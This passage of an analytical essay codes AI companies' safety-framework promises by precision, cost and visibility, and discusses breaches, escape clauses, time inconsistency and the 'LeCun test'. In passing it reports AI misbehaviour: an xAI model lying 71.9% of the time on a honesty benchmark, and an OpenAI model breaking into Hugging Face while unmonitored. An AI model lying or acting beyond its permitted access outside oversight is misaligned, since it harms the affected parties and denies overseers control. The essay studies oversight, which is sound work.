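In the table, a trigger or response is precise if two informed people with the same facts would agree on whether it had occurred, vague if they could easily disagree, and partial if it falls in between. Cost is low if keeping the promise takes only staff time, medium if it takes substantial engineering or computing power, and high if it means delaying or stopping work on a model. Visibility is how easily outsiders could check whether the promise was kept without a leak or an admission by the company.

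| Promise | Kind | Trigger | Response | Deadline | Cost when due | Named decider | Escape clause | Outside visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: test models every three months | Procedural | Precise | Partial | Date | Low | Yes | No | Low | Kept late |
| Anthropic, 2023: test with close to its best techniques | Procedural | Precise | Vague | Event | Low | Yes | No | Low | Breached |
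| Anthropic, 2023: define ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model | Procedural | Partial | Partial | Event | Medium | Yes | No | High | Revised before it fell due |
| Anthropic, 2026: publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Procedural | Precise | Precise | Date | Low | Yes | No | High | Kept |
| OpenAI, 2023: test versions fine-tuned for misuse | Procedural | Partial | Vague | None | Medium | Yes | No | Low | Breached, if the Financial Times was right |
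| Google, 2023: report on major new models (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Procedural | Vague | Partial | None | Low | No | No | High | Kept late, after a narrow reading |
| Google, 2025: reassess a model after a material gain (Deep Think) | Procedural | Vague | Partial | None | Low | Unclear | Yes | Low | Reinterpreted |
| xAI, 2025: update its draft framework within three months | Procedural | Precise | Precise | Date | Low | No | No | High | Kept late |
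| Anthropic, 2024: secure weights against most insiders | Substantive | Partial | Vague | Event | Medium | Yes | Yes | Low | Cannot be determined |
| Anthropic, 2025: apply ASL-3 safeguards when in doubt (Opus 4) | Substantive | Partial | Partial | Event | Medium | Yes | Yes | Medium | Kept |
| OpenAI, 2025: misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Substantive | Partial | Vague | Event | Medium | Yes | Yes | Medium | Reinterpreted |
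| xAI, 2025: release only models that lie less than half the time on MASK (Grok Code Fast 1) | Substantive | Precise | Precise | Event | High | Unclear | No | High | Breached |
| Google, 2024: put a model on hold if safeguards are not ready | Stopping | Partial | Vague | Event | High | Unclear | No | Low | Revised before it fell due |
| Meta, 2025: stop development at the critical threshold | Stopping | Vague | Precise | Event | High | Unclear | Yes, within the trigger | Low | Revised before it fell due |
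| Anthropic, 2025: pause training if security is not ready | Stopping | Partial | Precise | Event | High | Yes | Yes | Low | Revised before it fell due |
| OpenAI, 2025: halt development at Critical (Astra) | Stopping | Partial | Vague | Event | High | Yes | Yes | Low | Reinterpreted |

xAI's limit on lying was the easiest row to code. The trigger is the release of a model and the response is to withhold it if it lies half the time or more, so both are precise. The cost was high because xAI would have had to retrain the model or hold it back. Anyone could compare the published score with the limit. The text made no exception for coding models, so 71.9% was a breach.

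OpenAI's promise to halt was the hardest to code. The trigger is partial because experts could disagree about what counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, but a strong enough test result would settle the question. The response is vague because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" a standard, and the framework does not define that word. Visibility is low because outsiders learned about the pauses mainly from OpenAI. The outcome is "reinterpreted" because OpenAI halted only the work that did not meet its new controls, which a generous coder would count as keeping the promise and a strict one as breaching it.

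### How far to trust the comparison

The table covers five companies, and seven of its rows are about Anthropic. Most of the promises are included because somebody disputed them or the company admitted a lapse, and people seldom write about promises that were kept. The share of kept promises in the table is therefore not an estimate of how often companies keep their word. The table is more useful for comparing kinds of promises.

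The information about outcomes also comes largely from the companies. Outsiders know about Anthropic's late tests and missing techniques only because Anthropic listed them. On the public evidence, the conditions for three of the four promises to stop were never met, so their rows contain no decision about whether to stop.

The people who write a promise usually also decide whether to keep it. If executives write precise promises only where they expect to comply, precise promises will be kept more often even if the precision itself has no effect. The features also overlap. All three promises with a calendar date were also easy to keep, so the table can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the ease.

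### Cheap promises and promises to stop

Companies carried out four of the eight procedural promises, three of them late. They carried out one of the four substantive promises and none of the four stopping promises as written. They also carried out less demanding promises more often: four of the six least demanding, one of the five in the middle and none of the five most demanding.

A promise to stop is not broken if nothing has triggered it. Excluding untriggered promises leaves only OpenAI's, and one case is too few to support a rate. But Google, Meta and Anthropic all weakened or removed their promises before anyone could see whether they would honour them. Only one of the twelve other promises in the table is coded that way. Companies seem less willing to leave a demanding promise in place as its trigger approaches.

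Companies did not always keep promises that were easy to carry out. Anthropic left out basic testing techniques that took little effort, but nobody outside the company could see that they were missing. Of the easy promises, companies kept all three that outsiders could readily check, though two were late, and one of the three that were hard to check.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The delay of at least six weeks somewhat supports this, because it was costly and no text clearly required it. But Anthropic chose the delay's start and length, which a company can't do with a promise it made years earlier. Amodei also promised in the autumn to give evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and by the end of November he wrote that Anthropic had begun working with them. That fits the table's pattern better,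 because admitting evaluators costs much less than delaying a model.

### Precise wording changes how a promise fails

The table gives little support to the worry that precise triggers invite narrow readings, in which a company looks for a technical reason why its case falls just outside the words. Of the five promises with precise triggers, companies carried out three, breached two and reinterpreted none. The three promises that companies did reinterpret all had triggers and responses that were vague or partial. xAI did try a narrow reading when it argued that its limit did not suit a coding model, but this was easy to reject because the limit was a number.

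When a commitment is precise, companies tend to change its definitions. Anthropic revised its threshold for automating AI research twice in 2026, and each revision made the text more exact and excluded more cases. A company can also aim to stay just within a limit, as xAI may have done with the later model that lied 49% of the time.

OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself could be met only after months of rapid progress. Under one of the two definitions in OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation in four weeks. At that speed, a company that waited three months to confirm that the pace was sustained would have built about three new generations of models before it had to halt. The other definition, a superhuman research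 agent, could apply sooner but is much vaguer.

Anthropic removed some exact testing rules in 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. This is a fair reason to keep exact methods out of a policy, but it applies less to dates and hardly at all to a rule about who must see the results.

### Deadlines, deciders, resources and penalties

Companies carried out all three promises that had a calendar date, two of them late. But seven of the sixteen original signatories had no finished framework when the Seoul deadline passed. A date makes a lapse easy to notice, which helps only if someone cares about the lapse.

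Naming a decision-maker made no visible difference to whether promises were kept. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies name who makes the important decisions, and their ten rows in the table include all six possible outcomes. At both companies, the final decision usually belongs to executives who are also responsible for revenue. None of the sixteen promises gave an outsider the power to decide, so the table can't show whether that would work better.

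None of the sixteen promises came with a budget either. The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't specify an amount. Nolan reports that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These moves may improve its safeguards more than anything in the policy does, but Anthropic could reverse them without breaking a written promise.

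Penalties may lead companies to reinterpret their promises instead of openly breaking them. All three breaches happened before California's law took effect in January 2026, and all three reinterpretations happened afterwards. If companies now face a fine for an open breach, they have more reason to argue that a promise doesn't apply. But Google had already read a promise narrowly in 2025, and with only three cases of each kind, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

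The table is even less useful for testing whether past behaviour or managers' incentives affect whether a commitment is kept. Anthropic made the only two promises that were kept on time, but it also has the most rows in the table and discloses the most lapses. The cases don't show how executives' pay depended on launches or safety work.

### Building safeguards early

Suppose a safeguard takes eight months to build and a company's models will cross the threshold in seven. If the company starts building today, it will have to hold its model back for one month, compared with eight if it waits for the test result. Executives facing the longer delay will be much more tempted to find that the promise doesn't apply.

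Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 and OpenAI's with Astra fit this reasoning. Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards seven months before it needed them, and it launched Opus 4 with them in place. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest. Constantin reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was not being monitored at all because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then had to go through its research workloads one by one. In mid-August, it wrote that a significant number were still paused until staff had moved them to more secure environments.

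The two cases are hard to compare because they involve different dangers. Anthropic may also have started early because it already meant to comply. An early start helps only if somebody knows how to build the safeguard. Anthropic doubted that anyone knew how for the highest dangers, so it might still have had to pause after years of preparation.

Early safeguards also cost money even if the danger never arrives, as OpenAI's extra monitoring would, but they reduce the risk of a long halt later.

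### Escape clauses compared

Seven of the sixteen promises had an escape clause that depended on other companies' conduct or abilities. These clauses look similar but treat uncertainty about rivals in opposite ways.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It must first "rigorously confirm" that the risk has changed, and it must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the other developer.

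Anthropic's current clauses, in Appendix A of its policy, cover three scenarios. One applies if Anthropic has built or will soon build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic then promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it does. If a single rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but doesn't promise a delay.

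| Text | What the company promises by default | What changes the default | If the company can't tell what rivals are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Full safeguards | Confirmed release of a dangerous system by a less careful rival | Full safeguards still apply |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Full safeguards | A rival passing, or about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection | Full safeguards still apply |
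| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No delay for highly capable models | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful | No promise to delay |
| Google, version 2.0 | Its protocols, with a warning that adopting them all "may depend on" other companies | Google's view of what others have adopted | Google decides |
| Google, version 3.0 | An internal judgement that the risk is acceptable | Rivals' weaker safeguards can be part of that judgement | Google decides |

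Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors. Two publish convincing evidence that their models are safe, and the third publishes nothing. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about all its competitors, so neither of its promises to delay applies. The third company's silence would not release OpenAI from its own promise, because OpenAI could not confirm that the company lacked safeguards.

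Anthropic admits that these commitments are "necessarily high-level and limited" and that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. It chose the less demanding default for cases where the facts are unclear. Anthropic has a good argument for considering what rivals do, since the public is exposed to every company's models, but that argument is also consistent with a stricter default.

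The wording also affects whether outsiders would know that a company had used its clause. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with rivals, it has to explain this in a Risk Report. Google can take rivals into account in an internal judgement without announcing that it has set anything aside.

In none of the sixteen cases did a company publicly invoke a clause about its rivals. Reinterpreting or revising the promise was easier.

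### Why a sincere promise can become unattractive

The problem behind many of these cases is what economists call time inconsistency. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan can be the best one when it is announced but not when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People expect the government to protect them once they have moved in, so they build houses there anyway, and the government then finds it best to build the defences.

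A promise to pause can work in the same way. Suppose a company gains 50 units of value from promising to pause, because governments regulate it less strictly and careful researchers want to work there. The promise has a one-in-five chance of requiring a pause, which would lose the company 200 units. The expected loss is 40, so the promise is worth making.

When the pause falls due, the company already has its 50 and can't lose that by breaking its promise. It would lose 200 by keeping the promise but only 60, in trust, by breaking it, so it breaks it. A government that can work this out in advance won't believe the promise, and the company never gets the 50. The company would have been better off if it could have bound itself to keep the promise.

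In this example the promise becomes credible if breaking it costs more than 200, or if early safeguards bring the cost of a pause below 60. The company could also let somebody without a stake in the launch decide.

A promise that nobody can change has a drawback. If half of all alarms are false, a company with a rigid rule will pause unnecessarily half the time. The economist Susanne Lohmann studied this trade-off in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), in which a government hands interest rates to a strict central banker but can overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 300, the government accepts an ordinary loss of 200 but intervenes when following the banker would mean a loss of 500, so it overrules the banker only in emergencies.

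The conditions in OpenAI's escape clause discourage its use, since OpenAI has to make an embarrassing announcement and stay safer than its rival. But they matter only if there is no easier way out. Anthropic can change its policy with its board's approval after consulting the Trust, and it promises to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect. A company with that option has little reason to meet the conditions of an escape clause.

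Anthropic explains dropping its pause differently, as a collective action problem. It argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe, which might be true even if Anthropic could bind itself perfectly. Nolan's report on the November announcement fits this explanation. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic will try only 14 days by itself. A company might well accept a longer wait if its rivals had to wait too.

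But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and METR had already proposed an exception for reckless ones. Revising a commitment when a predictable problem arrives is closer to time inconsistency than to learning. Anthropic did learn that its tests gave ambiguous results and that governments were slow to act.

### Telling learning from erosion

A looser text is not always a worse one. Five questions help to tell whether a company has learned something or is escaping a promise:

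- Does the change ask more of the company or less?
- How close was the company to the trigger or to its next release?
- Did outsiders hear about the change before it took effect?
- Do the stated reasons cover what changed, and could they have persuaded someone with no product to launch?
- Who approved the change, and could they have refused without harming their own interests?

Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to judge in this way because it keeps its old texts and publishes reasons.

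| Question | Testing interval, October 2024 | Insider security, May 2025 | Promise to pause, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Looser, from three months to six | Looser, with more insiders left out | Much looser on stopping, stricter on reporting |
| Timing | After a three-day lapse, with all models at ASL-2 | Eight days before the release of Opus 4 | Before any known trigger, as one AI research threshold was becoming hard to rule out |
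| Notice | Announced the day it took effect | Announced the day it took effect | Announced the day it took effect |
| Reasons | Specific, with a list of lapses | Specific about the danger, silent about the timing | Detailed, but partly about cost and competition |
| Approval | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Judgement | Mostly learning | Mostly erosion | Mostly erosion, openly explained |

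The longer testing interval reduced a burden, but Anthropic had evidence that the shorter one led to rushed tests. It also made the change when no model was near the threshold. It would have had much the same reason to make the change even without a product to launch.

The timing of the insider change is harder to defend than its substance. Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were a more likely route to mass misuse than theft, and that may be correct. But it could have made the same argument in October 2024, when it wrote the stricter standard, and it has not explained what it learned in the seven months before the change. If Anthropic had made the change in January 2025, or given two months' notice, there would be a stronger case that the change reflected something it had learned.

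Anthropic's evidence about ambiguous tests supports a different kind of threshold for pausing, and its new reports give outsiders more to examine. Neither required Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause. It could have kept a narrower promise, for example to pause if its own staff found clear evidence of severe danger.

The approval row is the same in all three columns, so it doesn't distinguish them. The reasons a company gives for a change can be more informative. Google's 2026 change to its rule on reassessing models would do badly by that measure, because Google left the new condition out of its change log.

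Anthropic says it will try not to revise its Roadmap goals "in a less ambitious direction simply because we are unable to achieve them", but it did not apply the same standard to its safety policy itself.

OpenAI's promised rewrite of its framework will be a good case for judging whether a company is learning from experience or weakening its commitments. Constantin reports that OpenAI thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. The timing is bad, since OpenAI announced the rewrite eleven days after it paused work on Astra. But OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations, and it had a lot to learn from that summer. A published Critical standard as detailed as the one for High models would be evidence of learning, while just deleting the halt clause would weaken the framework.

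### Would the text bind a sceptic?

Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed another way to judge a framework in his essay *The Checklist* (2024). His "LeCun test" is named after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who is known for dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe. Under this test, if another company adopted a good framework as binding and put someone who thinks the danger is mostly nonsense in charge of carrying it out, the company should still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see.

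The test is useful even though companies don't usually put a sceptic in charge, because staff leave and a sincere executive under pressure to launch may start to reason like one. Karnofsky described such pressure inside Anthropic, where some people believed in the danger.

OpenAI's rule that it must "sufficiently minimize" a risk fails the test, because a sceptic could honestly decide that the risk was already small enough and release the model without building any safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework did somewhat better. It required safeguards when there was doubt about whether a model had reached a threshold, but a sceptic wouldn't have had many doubts. Appendix A would barely restrict a sceptic, who could always judge the evidence about rivals too weak.

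xAI's limit on lying passes in one sense. A sceptic would have seen the 71.9% and either held the model back or broken the rule in public, as xAI did. But the limit measures so little of the danger that obeying it would not make the company much safer.

Anthropic's 2023 tests of whether a model could act by itself probably came closest to passing as a whole, because the policy fixed both the tasks and the pass mark. A sceptic could have run the tests and would have had to accept the result, but Anthropic kept those tasks for only about a year.

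A framework can also pass without fixed tests if someone outside the company judges the results, which Anthropic favours for the whole industry. The tests could then change every few months, but a sceptic inside the company would still have to convince the outside judge.
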